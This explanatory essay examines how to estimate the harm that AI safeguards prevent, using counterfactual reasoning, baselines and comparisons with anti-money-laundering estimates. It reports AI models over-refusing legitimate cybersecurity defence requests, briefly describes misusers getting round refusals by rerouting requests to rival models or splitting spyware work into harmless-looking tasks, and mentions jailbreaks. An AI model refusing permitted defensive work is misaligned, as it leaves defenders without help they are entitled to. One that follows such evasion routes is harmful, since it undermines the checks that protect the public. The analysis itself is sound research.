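# Measuring the harm that AI safeguards prevent

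## What it means to say that a safeguard prevented harm

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or from helping someone else cause it. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse to explain how to build a bomb and requiring a person to approve a payment before an AI system sends it. Developers and regulators want to know how much harm safeguards prevent, since safeguards cost money and also turn away people with honest purposes. The harm prevented is the difference between the harm that occurs with the safeguard and the harm that would have occurred without it. It cannot simply be counted, because there is no record of what would have happened without the safeguard.

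Suppose a developer's filter blocks 1,000 requests as harmful in a month, and the developer announces that the filter prevented harm. Suppose also that someone could find out who sent each request, why, and what they did next (all the numbers here are invented). The requests came from 400 people, because many tried again after a refusal. Three hundred of them were curious, were testing the filter, or had a legitimate purpose that the filter misclassified. The other 100 meant to do harm, but 80 of them lacked the skill, money or patience to succeed even with a full answer. The remaining 20 would have succeeded with a full answer, but 15 of them succeeded anyway after rewording the request or taking it to another company's model, so the filter prevented five harmful acts.

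Slightly different assumptions would change the answer to zero or 20, while the developer's log would still show 1,000 blocks. The log can also miss averted harm, because it leaves out people who expect a refusal and never ask.

OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of five leading politicians in the month before that year's US election, and reported the figure under the heading "Preventing deepfakes". The rule covered images of any real person, so the total presumably includes jokes as well as attempts at deception, and OpenAI gave no breakdown. Refused users could also try other image generators, and they still can. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated earlier tests of six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI's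 *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) gives no count of refusals. It says ChatGPT now answers requests for pictures of election interference with a cartoon-like illustration instead of a realistic image, a change that a count of refusals would not capture.

### Safeguards, misuse and accidents

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out the measures that a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant might combine:

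- Refusal training: the developer trains the model to decline requests that could help someone cause large-scale harm.
- Classifiers: separate programs check each request and each answer, and block the ones that look harmful.
- Identity checks: users must show who they are, so that a banned user has trouble opening a new account.
- Account bans: the developer suspends and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities.
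- Bounties: the developer pays people who report a jailbreak, which is a way of putting a request so that the safeguards fail.
- Patching: the developer retrains the model and the classifiers on newly found jailbreaks.

All of these address misuse, where a person intends harm, but AI also causes harm by accident. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) studied more than 200 incidents and sorted the causes into intentional ones, such as hackers using a chatbot to write phishing messages, and unintentional ones, such as errors by the system or by the people supervising it. One of the accidents shows that a safeguard's existence is weak evidence that it prevents harm. A testing company used voice recognition software to catch people who sat English tests on behalf of UK visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. As a safeguard, two members of staff had to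 agree before the company invalidated a result. Reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas because of those decisions.

Hoffmann notes that intent is a matter of degree, with negligence and recklessness as intermediate cases. It can also be unknowable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. If they did not, the danger was a laboratory accident or someone else's later use of the results, and answering the request would quite possibly have caused no harm.

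The practical difference for measurement is that people who want something, unlike faulty software, look for a way around an obstacle. The request had come through a platform that resold access to AI models. Its developer built a mechanism that redirected requests to a competitor's model if Claude, Anthropic's model, would refuse them. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days.

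### Two outcomes, only one of them visible

Statisticians think about such questions in terms of potential outcomes. Every attempt to cause harm has two: the harm that follows if the safeguard is in place, and the harm that follows if it is not. The quantity of interest is the gap between them:

harm averted = expected harm without the safeguard − expected harm with the safeguard

"Expected" means weighted by probability, so that a 1% chance of $1 million in damage counts as $10,000. The situation without the safeguard, all else equal, is the counterfactual. (Whether "without" means no safeguard at all or, say, last year's filter is a choice that the analyst has to state.)

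In any single case, only one of the two outcomes happens. If the filter blocks a request, nobody sees what that person would have done with the answer. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue formally in *Counterfactual harm* that because no one can measure both outcomes together, data alone cannot determine what an action did in a particular case. Determining that requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about how actions produce outcomes.

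A trial can measure a treatment's average effect on a group, however, as a medical example from the same paper shows. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. In groups of 1,000, about 500 untreated patients die, compared with 200 on either treatment. If patients are assigned at random, the untreated group shows what would have happened to the treated group without treatment. The trial can therefore establish that each treatment results in 300 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but not which patients it saved.

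The trial cannot distinguish a treatment that saves 300 patients and harms none from one that saves 400 who would have died but kills 100 who would have lived, because both prevent 300 deaths on balance. Safeguards can also cause some harm while preventing more. A filter that stops a poisoner may also turn away a parent whose child has swallowed a pill. Net harm averted is gross harm averted minus the harm that the safeguard causes. Comparing groups gives only the net figure, and only for the kinds of harm that somebody measured.

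The method needs similar groups, enough cases, and an observable outcome. With AI, observing the outcome is usually the obstacle, because developers see what users ask but seldom learn what they did next. Groups can also contaminate each other, for instance when a blocked user borrows an unblocked user's account.

### The chain from people to harm

Expected harm is too large a thing to estimate in one go, so analysts break it into links. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a product for each type of attack:

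expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Adding up the harm from all types of attack, then subtracting the same sum for a baseline without AI, gives the harm that AI adds. Similarly, subtracting an AI system's total with a safeguard from its total without one gives the harm that the safeguard prevents. The calculation should also include, as its first step, the number of people who might attempt an attack, because a safeguard can affect whether they try.

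The invented example from the beginning fits this scheme. We now add 20 people who would have tried but gave up entirely because they expected a refusal, and we assume that each success causes $10,000 of damage.

| Link (invented numbers) | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| People who might try | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts | 120 | 100 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 20% | 15% |
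| Successes | 24 | 15 |
| Harm per success | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm | $240,000 | $150,000 |

The filter averts $90,000 of harm. Some of its 1,000 blocks prevent five acts that would have caused $50,000 of harm in total. The other $40,000 is the harm that four of the 20 people who never asked would have caused, and it doesn't appear in any log.

An attack's chance of success often depends on how its steps or routes combine. Suppose an intrusion into a computer network takes five steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked (these figures are again invented). The whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and a safeguard that halves the chance at one step halves the chance of the whole. A safeguard achieves less when it blocks only one of several routes. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and the same chance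 through a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%. Blocking phishing completely still leaves a 30% chance.

How much harm a safeguard prevents depends largely on uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm when they use an AI system instead of the tools they would otherwise use. If a search engine would help an attacker just as much, an AI system's refusal to answer prevents no harm.

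When a safeguard reduces the number of attempts, the success rate among the remaining attempts may go up, because the people who carry on after a refusal are probably more determined than those who quit, and perhaps more skilled. If it does, an analyst who multiplies the links together while holding the success rate fixed will overstate the harm averted.

### Activity, outcome and impact

Blocks, bans and reports are the developer's activity. The outcome is a change in how many attempts succeed, and the impact is a change in harm in the world. A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how much these can differ.

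In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was soon to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account and searched for the campaign online. It found YouTube videos with at most four views and a meme with 108, and judged that the operation had achieved little.

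So there was activity, but the campaign ran anyway. Its impact was small, but that isn't evidence that the refusal worked, because the user said that social media platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. ChatGPT might have supplied a better plan, but there is no way to tell. Another case in the same document suggests that AI help matters less to such campaigns than one might think. A Russian operation generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI traced six of them. One got over 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. News coverage of the Japanese case nonetheless led with the activity, as in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

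Experts also infer from disrupted misuse that safeguards prevented harm. *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, responds to Anthropic's account of the misuse it had found. According to the commentary, the most encouraging point is that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts. It concludes that the risks "remain manageable precisely because" companies and governments invest in safeguards and transparency. That may be right, but the cases cannot establish it, because they are only the ones Anthropic caught, and disruption did not always change the result. In one case, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the design work on Claude, but the platform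 ran on local models and stayed in use.

### The comparison with money laundering

Governments have faced this problem for decades with anti-money-laundering (AML) rules. Money laundering means disguising the source of money from crime. AML rules require banks and other firms to identify their customers and to send the authorities a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks as if it might be criminal. The reasoning is that fewer people would commit crimes for money if they could not safely keep and spend it. The international effort took shape around 1990, after a UN convention on drug trafficking in 1988 and the founding in 1989 of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standards. Governments have since extended the duties from banks to accountants, lawyers, estate agents and car dealers.

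In *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, the criminologist Levi (2020) reviewed what anti-money-laundering (AML) rules had achieved. Regulators fined financial institutions $36 billion between 2008 and 2019, and applying the rules costs far more than the criminal money recovered. When countries review each other's performance, they ask for numbers of reports, prosecutions and confiscations, while the effects of prevention are "assumed rather than measured". Levi argues that discussions of effectiveness confuse activity with outcomes. The review found no basis for concluding that AML had substantially reduced any type of crime, which leaves open whether the rules work.

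Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules closely resemble AI safeguards in several ways. Both require private firms to watch their own customers, at considerable expense, for a small number who hide and adapt. Launderers split large sums into deposits below the reporting threshold. Similarly, an Iranian group that Anthropic caught building spyware split the work into programming tasks that looked harmless. Claude had refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well against these smaller tasks. Nearly every country now applies some version of AML rules, so nobody can observe what would happen without them.

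AI developers can test a safeguard more directly than banks can, by switching a filter off and sending the same request again. No bank can test how an economy would behave without anti-money-laundering controls. The comparison with money laundering is weakest for the worst harms that people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, because these are rare or have never occurred. Laundering happens all the time, so researchers have cases to study, even though they cannot agree on the total. When Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a numerical estimate.

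## Stating the claim: which safeguard, compared with what

An estimate of harm averted needs a claim that specifies the safeguard, the people it should stop, the harm and its unit, the period, and the baseline, which is the situation to compare with the safeguarded one. A developer's claim that its safeguards prevent cyberattacks may well be true, but it is too vague to measure. An analyst could try to measure this version: during 2026, the filter on a company's chatbot reduced the number of bank accounts that people with no programming experience broke into, compared with the same chatbot with the filter off and its other safeguards still on.

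### Safeguard, people, harm and period

An analyst who names a safeguard should also say where it runs. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with making biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors' chats ran without these classifiers until April 2026. An estimate of the harm the classifiers prevented over those months has to count those chats as unprotected.

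It matters who is trying to cause harm, because few safeguards work equally well against everyone. A refusal that ends a novice's project may delay an expert by only a few hours. OpenAI's main threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns "novices", whom it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has one chapter on individuals or small groups who make known weapons and another on better-resourced teams, some with expert help, who make new ones.

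Even a single company can use two different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards, counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Stopping an attack that would have killed 200 people would therefore count as preventing harm under the second framework but not the first. The choice of unit raises a similar problem in work against money laundering, where a rule might reduce the amount of money criminals launder without reducing the amount of drugs they sell.

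The time period a claim covers matters when a safeguard delays people instead of stopping them. If a banned user takes two weeks to find another tool and then carries out the planned attack, the ban prevents an attack this week but doesn't reduce the number of attacks over the year.

### Four baselines

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to write software that steals bank passwords. They use whatever tools they can get, including one developer's AI model, which has a safeguard against such requests. With that safeguard in place, 130 succeed. The table compares that figure with four baselines (all the numbers are invented).

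| Baseline | Successes under the baseline | Harm averted (baseline minus 130) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the safeguard | 200 | 70 |
| The best alternative available today (this model withdrawn, rival models still on offer) | 120 | −10 |
| No AI model from anyone, but today's other tools | 50 | −80 |
| The tools of 2021 | 40 | −90 |

The developer can truthfully say that its safeguard averts 70 successful attacks a year, even though there are 80 more attacks than there would be without AI. A negative number in the last column means that harm is higher than under the baseline, despite the safeguard.

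The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to keep the safeguard needs the figure of 70. A developer deciding whether to withdraw the model should compare it with the best alternative. Withdrawal would prevent only ten attacks, because most people would switch to a rival. The comparison with no AI at all measures what the whole industry adds. That matters to a government, but no single developer can bring about a world without AI. Using a fixed past date keeps the baseline constant while tools improve.

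The figure of 70 also depends on what alternatives are available. With the safeguard on, many of the people it blocks turn to a rival model. If no rival existed, they would use search engines and manuals instead, and perhaps only 60 would succeed, so the same safeguard would prevent 140 attacks.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend expressing uplift as the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance with existing tools such as search engines. They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. If a regulator adopted that figure as a limit, the model without its safeguard would reach it compared with the tools of 2021 (200 ÷ 40 = 5), but not compared with today's non-AI tools (200 ÷ 50 = 4) or the best rival (about 1.7).

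### What developers compare their models with

OpenAI uses a baseline with a fixed date for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at that level. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28, has the same wording for its middle tier. The baseline for the tier below is public information and search engines, with no date.

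The wording may change. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI still applied the 2025 wording of its top cybersecurity threshold to a new model, Astra. That threshold has no baseline, so a model meets it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, regardless of what other tools can do.

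Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date protects against a gradual rise in risk that nobody decides on. Suppose 4% of would-be attackers succeeded with the tools of 2021, and six AI models released since then each raised the rate by two percentage points (invented numbers again). A rule that allows an increase of up to three points over the best existing model would approve all six, although the rate has quadrupled to 16%. But a comparison with a fixed date becomes less informative about any single model over time. By 2026, a model can be far more helpful to attackers than the tools of 2021 and still add nothing to what its rivals offer.

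Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models in this way. They accept that added risk, which they call marginal risk, is usually sensible to measure, but they object to using a competitor as the baseline. Relaxing a safeguard against misuse leaves total risk unchanged only if attackers know about the competitor's model,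 can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both, and they doubt all three conditions. The reasoning fails more plainly for accidents, because if a second chatbot starts giving bad medical advice, more people receive bad advice.

The comparison can also mislead when two models could each enable the same catastrophe. Williams and colleagues quote Meta's 2025 framework, under which a model is critically dangerous only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Neither model would meet that test. They compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, but some courts hold all five operators liable anyway.

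Anthropic assesses risk in two ways. Its February 2026 report defines marginal risk as what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. "Absolute" risk is the level that would exist across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Under this definition, a developer can't excuse its own risk by saying that others are just as bad. (Williams and colleagues use "absolute" differently, to mean the total amount of risk.) The blogger thezvi (2026) says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition again covers both.

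Anthropic expresses its overall risk ratings in words. In February it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. Such ratings can inform a release decision, but nobody can subtract one from another to calculate how much harm a safeguard prevented.

### When people succeed with or without AI

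In a hypothetical large trial, non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each gets $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab. Half have an AI mentor, and the rest have only the internet. They have to find a method, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' identity checks and learn the manual skills. Most people in both groups succeed.

That would be alarming, but it would also suggest that AI makes little difference, so safeguards on AI models probably can't reduce the risk much. Even if a model refused every harmful request, people would only move from the group that succeeds with AI to the group that succeeds without it. Controls on the sale of materials would affect both groups.

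This reasoning is sound, but the result would hold only for that task, those people and that date. A more dangerous virus might be harder to make, and the internet alone might not be enough. People without $50,000 and a laboratory might need an AI system to find a cheaper route. A later model might help more. Because the organisers recruited everyone to try, the trial would also miss people who attempt the task only because an AI system makes it look feasible. A trial in which both groups failed would have the same limits, so a developer should not cite it as proof that a stronger model needs no safeguards.

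### Sharing credit among several safeguards

Most AI systems have several safeguards, and they often stop the same attempts. Suppose that 100 attempts would succeed without any safeguards. Safeguard A alone would stop 80 of them, safeguard B alone would stop 70, and both together would stop 90. If each team reports how many attempts its safeguard would stop alone, the claims add up to 150, which is more than the total number of attempts.

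The reason is that both safeguards catch the same 60 attempts. A alone catches another 20, B alone catches ten, and the last ten get past both. If the two safeguards missed attempts independently, only six would get past both (20% of 30% of 100), so some attempts are probably hard for both safeguards to catch.

| Way of counting | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard alone | 80 | 70 | 150 |
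| Each as an addition to the other | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 50 | 40 | 90 |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the gains from cooperation among the players. The analyst considers every order in which the safeguards could be introduced and averages what each one adds. A adds 80 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, for an average of 50. B adds 70 or 10, for an average of 40. With two safeguards, this method splits the 60 shared attempts equally.

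A developer that has no safeguards and can add only one should compare 80 with 70. One that has both and is considering dropping B should use 10, the number of additional attempts that would succeed without it. Together, the two safeguards prevent 90 successful attempts. The Shapley figures are useful for dividing credit or a budget between teams because they add up to this total. But they don't predict the result of any decision. A's Shapley figure is 50, for example, but no choice about A changes the number of successes by 50.

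Mixing up the figures can lead to paying for a safeguard that isn't worth its cost. Suppose B costs as much as the harm from 25 successful attempts. While A is running, B stops only ten attempts that would otherwise succeed, so it isn't worth adding on that basis, though it would look worthwhile if credited with stopping 70 or 40. B also has some value as a backup. If A is out of action 10% of the time, B stops an average of 16 attempts (90% of 10 plus 10% of 70), which is still too few to cover its cost.

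Credit is harder to divide when the safeguards belong to different organisations. In the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, OpenAI refused to help with the planning and social media platforms removed the accounts, and neither can easily find out what would have happened without the other's action. The Shapley value doesn't remove that difficulty, because to calculate it the analyst needs to know what every combination of safeguards would achieve, and ten safeguards have 1,024 combinations.

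### Subtracting the harm that safeguards cause

These are all gross figures, which leave out harm that the safeguards themselves cause. Cybersecurity is a clear example, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 real interactions with AI models from a US competition. In the competition, students defend live computer systems against professional testers who play the attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, or about 290, although every request had a legitimate purpose.

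The models most often refused some of the most important work. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident. They refused none about reading system logs, a task that involves few attack-related words. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. When the researchers removed such statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

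The study shows that refusals affect people who aren't attackers, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm. A refused student may have rephrased the question, used another tool or lost control of a server. Counting each refusal as harm would repeat the mistake of counting each block as harm averted. The data include no real attackers, so they can't show how many attacks the same refusals would have stopped. Campbell's claim that attackers face no equivalent constraints is too strong, because an attacker who uses the same model can meet the same refusals.

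Rules against money laundering have a similar side effect, which bankers call de-risking. A bank risks a fine if it keeps a suspicious customer, but closing the account mostly hurts the customer. Banks therefore have a reason to close accounts that are probably legitimate, such as those of charities working in war zones or small firms that send migrants' money home. A developer has much the same incentives when it sets a filter's sensitivity, because a harmful answer may bring scandal or a lawsuit, while a user who gets an unnecessary refusal usually just leaves.

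The harm from refusals can decide whether a safeguard is worth having. The filter in the earlier invented example averted $90,000 of harm. Suppose it also refuses 200 requests from people defending computer systems, and each refusal that delays a repair lets attackers do $4,000 of damage. If 5% of the refusals delay a repair, they cause $40,000 of harm, and the net harm averted is $50,000. If 12% do, they cause $96,000 of harm, and the filter causes $6,000 more harm than it prevents.

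## Estimating how much harm would have been attempted

A test can show how much a safeguard lowers an attacker's chance of success, but not how many attackers there are. Suppose a filter cuts that chance from 20% to 10% (invented numbers). It would prevent ten successful attacks a year if 100 people would try, and 1,000 if 10,000 would. The developer can say that the filter halves the success rate without knowing the number of attempts, but needs an estimate of it to state the harm prevented as a number of attacks or an amount of money. The developer's log gives only part of that number, because it omits people who expected a refusal and never tried.

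Researchers have faced the same problem with money laundering since the late 1980s. Their totals became famous, although the evidence behind them was thin.

### Where "2 to 5% of world output" came from

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) made an early estimate of money laundering in 1990. Pietschmann and Walker (2011) retrace the calculation in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a study for the UN's drugs office. The FATF put drug sales in the United States and Europe at $124 billion in 1988 and judged that about $85 billion of this was available for laundering. It then in effect assumed that drugs accounted for a quarter of all laundering, which gave a total of $340 billion, or 2% of world output.

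The result depends heavily on the assumption that drugs account for a quarter of all laundering. The same method would give 1% of world output if the share were half, and 5% if it were a tenth.

Estimates from other methods varied even more. The IMF (1997) described how law enforcement agencies estimated the size of the whole underground economy from what they knew about individual types of crime. Their results ranged from 4% to 33% of national output for the United States, and from 1% to 15% for the United Kingdom. Because of this variation, people came to rely on "consensus" numbers.

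The best known of these numbers comes from a speech to the FATF in February 1998 by Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He said that 2 to 5% of world output "would probably be a consensus range" (Camdessus, 1998, *Address by Michel Camdessus*). He added that the IMF could not guarantee the accuracy of its figures and that the FATF certainly had a better evaluation. But the FATF was still trying to produce one. It gave up in 2000 for lack of data, according to the economist Peter Reuter, who had worked on the attempt. *Measuring Global Money Laundering* (Walker and Unger, 2009) reports that even academics who did intensive studies within the IMF could not find out how anyone had arrived at the range.

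Later sources soon dropped the caution. Judah's *Dirty money is now big business*, in a British newspaper, quoted Camdessus without the words "would probably be a consensus range" or the warning about accuracy. The UN Information Service's press release *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011) described the range as "previously established" by the IMF. Jojarth applied the 1998 percentages to the world's output in 2010 and got $1.3 to $3.2 trillion. Global Issues' *Stopping Criminals from Laundering Their Trillions* (2019) presented the range as a recent United Nations estimate of $1.6 to $4 trillion a year. The top of the range had been $1.5 trillion in 1998. It rose because the world economy grew, and would have risen just as much if the amount of laundering had stayed the same.

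### Walker's gravity model

In 1995, the Australian criminologist John Walker made the first serious attempt to calculate how much money is laundered worldwide. His model estimates how much criminal money each country generates, then allocates that money among the countries where criminals might launder it.

For the first part, Walker multiplied the number of crimes of each type by the average proceeds per crime. Many countries had no usable crime data, so Walker filled the gaps with regional averages. For the proceeds per crime, Walker used Australian figures and adjusted them for each country's income. The share of the proceeds that criminals launder came from a survey of experts.

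The second part borrows from physics. Newton's law holds that the pull between two objects grows with their masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. Economists use a similar formula to predict trade. In Walker's version, the share of country A's criminal money that goes to country B is proportional to:

attractiveness of B ÷ (distance from A to B)²

Attractiveness is B's income per person multiplied by a score:

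3 × bank secrecy + government attitude + SWIFT membership − 3 × conflict − corruption + 15

SWIFT is the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. A rich, peaceful country with secretive banks therefore gets a high score.

Suppose criminals in one country have $9 billion to send abroad and can choose between only two countries (the numbers are invented). Country X has an attractiveness of 10 and is 1,000 km away. Country Y has an attractiveness of 20 and is 2,000 km away. Y is twice as attractive, but doubling the distance divides the pull by four, so Y has half the pull of X. The model therefore assigns $6 billion to X and $3 billion to Y. A later Dutch version did not square the distance, which would give each country $4.5 billion.

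Economists could check their trade formula against customs records, and it predicted trade well, but nobody has records of laundering to check Walker's formula against. Walker and Unger admit this, and that its weights are arbitrary. These weaknesses affect how laundering is allocated among countries more than the world total, which depends on the estimates of criminal proceeds. The 1995 total was $2.85 trillion, well above the top of Camdessus's range.

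Walker and Unger also give two estimates of the money laundered in Australia in 2004, which show how uncertain the proceeds are even in a country with good data. The total was 2.8 billion Australian dollars from an expert survey and 6.3 billion from a calculation based on the costs of crime. The totals differ by a factor of about two, but the amounts for drugs differ by a factor of nine (317 million against 2.9 billion).

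Supporters of the model cite its agreement with other estimates, but this may be weak evidence that the model is accurate. According to Walker's *How Big is Global Money Laundering?* (1999), it closely "predicts" a range of expert assessments. Walker and Unger add that it puts illicit flows from developing countries at $850 billion, close to the $800 billion estimated by Raymond Baker, who founded a group that campaigns for financial transparency. But less than a third of Baker's figure came from crimes such as drug dealing and smuggling, and most of it came from companies that misprice their trade, often to avoid tax. Agreement with experts is also weak evidence if the experts took their numbers from the same few publications.

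### The UN's average of earlier estimates

In a 2011 UN study, Pietschmann and Walker averaged earlier estimates of criminals' worldwide income and got 3.6% of world output, or $2.1 trillion in 2009. They estimated that criminals launder around 70% of their income. Their best estimate of the amount available for laundering was $1.6 trillion, or 2.7% of world output, with a range from 2.1% to 4%. They noted a "surprising convergence" among the different groups of estimates.

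Averaging reduces error only if the estimates are independent, and these were not. Six of the 18 published estimates came from one economist, Friedrich Schneider, who applied the same method to successive years. Two were Walker's, and one of those drew on Schneider's work. Walker's other estimate, 9.5% of world output, raised the average from about 3.3% to 3.6% by itself.

The most detailed evidence, national estimates from six rich countries, implied that criminals launder about 1.8% of output, which is below Camdessus's range. Pietschmann and Walker thought the range should probably not be lowered, because crime seems to be larger relative to the economy in poor countries. They multiplied the 1.8% by 1.4, which gave 2.5%, inside the range. Their reason is plausible, but the factor of 1.4 came from Baker's figures, which consist mostly of trade mispricing, while the 1.8% excluded tax evasion.

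### Whether anyone needs the total

Levi calls such totals "facts by repetition" and found no evidence that anyone uses them as a baseline for judging anti-money-laundering rules. If governments did, Levi suggests, they might have to abandon the rules or change them drastically. Citing Reuter, Levi writes that Walker's model has appealed more to policymakers than to serious economists and criminologists. Levi doubts the value of even an order-of-magnitude figure, because researchers know so little about how much offenders save. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, found no reliable consensus on the amount of laundering, and compared the policy's costs and benefits instead of measuring its effectiveness.

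Defenders of these estimates argue that governments have to set priorities somehow. Walker and Unger argue that politicians compare problems by what they seem to cost. They say fraud became a much higher priority in Australia because it was estimated to cost ten times as much as drug crime. Ferwerda, van Saase and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating money laundering flows with a gravity model-based simulation*, argue that countries also need to know what kind of flow they have, because a country where local criminals launder their own proceeds needs different measures from one that foreign money passes through.

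The revision of the Australian estimates supports part of this defence. In 1998, Walker put the proceeds of fraud at 6.7 to 13.8 billion Australian dollars, against 1.2 billion for drugs. A revision for 2003 put fraud at 3 to 3.5 billion and drugs at 2 billion. Fraud remained the larger problem, but by less than a factor of two. Rough estimates may be good enough to rank problems of very different sizes, but not to calculate how much harm a policy averts, which requires knowing their actual size.

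### The share of criminal money that the authorities intercept

Critics of anti-money-laundering rules often divide the money authorities seize by the total criminals make or launder. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol put the result at about 0.1%, or roughly $3 billion out of $3 trillion a year. Pietschmann and Walker's figure is 0.2%. Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* gives 1.1% as the highest estimate, from a 2016 report by Europol, the EU's police agency.

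Pol's rate is half the UN's almost entirely because its denominator is larger. The two numerators are about the same, since 0.2% of $1.6 trillion is $3.2 billion. The table divides $3 billion by several published totals.

| Estimated total per year | Amount | Share intercepted if seizures are $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering from transnational crime, 2009 (Pietschmann and Walker) | $580 billion | 0.5% |
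| 2% of world output, 2009 | $1.2 trillion | 0.25% |
| All laundering, 2009 (Pietschmann and Walker) | $1.6 trillion | 0.2% |
| Walker's model, 1995 | $2.85 trillion | 0.1% |
| Pol's total | $3 trillion | 0.1% |

The numerator has problems of its own. Police who find cash in a drug dealer's car have seized criminal money, but they may not have needed any bank's report to do it. Definitions also differ. Pietschmann and Walker cite a US rate of 0.4%, which counts fines and restitution as well as seizures. (The numbers they give, $665 million out of $300 billion, actually come to 0.2%.)

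The share seized is tiny on any of these totals, but Judge and Kashyap argue that seizures are a poor guide to whether the rules work. The authorities would seize little whether the rules failed or deterred most criminals from trying. An ineffective system could even seize large sums if there were enough dirty money.

The interception rate doesn't show how much laundering the rules deter either. Suppose criminals would launder $1 trillion a year if there were no rules (invented numbers). If the rules deter nobody and the authorities seize $2 billion, the interception rate is 0.2%. If the rules deter 95% of the laundering and the authorities seize $100 million of the remaining $50 billion, the rate is still 0.2%, even though the rules have prevented $950 billion of laundering. Judge and Kashyap take the low rates as a sign of significant room for improvement, which may well be right but doesn't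 follow from the rates alone.

If an AI developer divides the number of accounts it bans by the estimated number of abusive accounts, the resulting percentage has the same defects. A low percentage might mean that the safeguards miss most abuse, but it leaves out everyone they deterred.

### How errors multiply

The number of attempts is only one of the quantities needed to get from the number of people to the amount of harm, and the others are uncertain too. Suppose an analyst multiplies five estimates together and is 90% confident, for each one, that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate.

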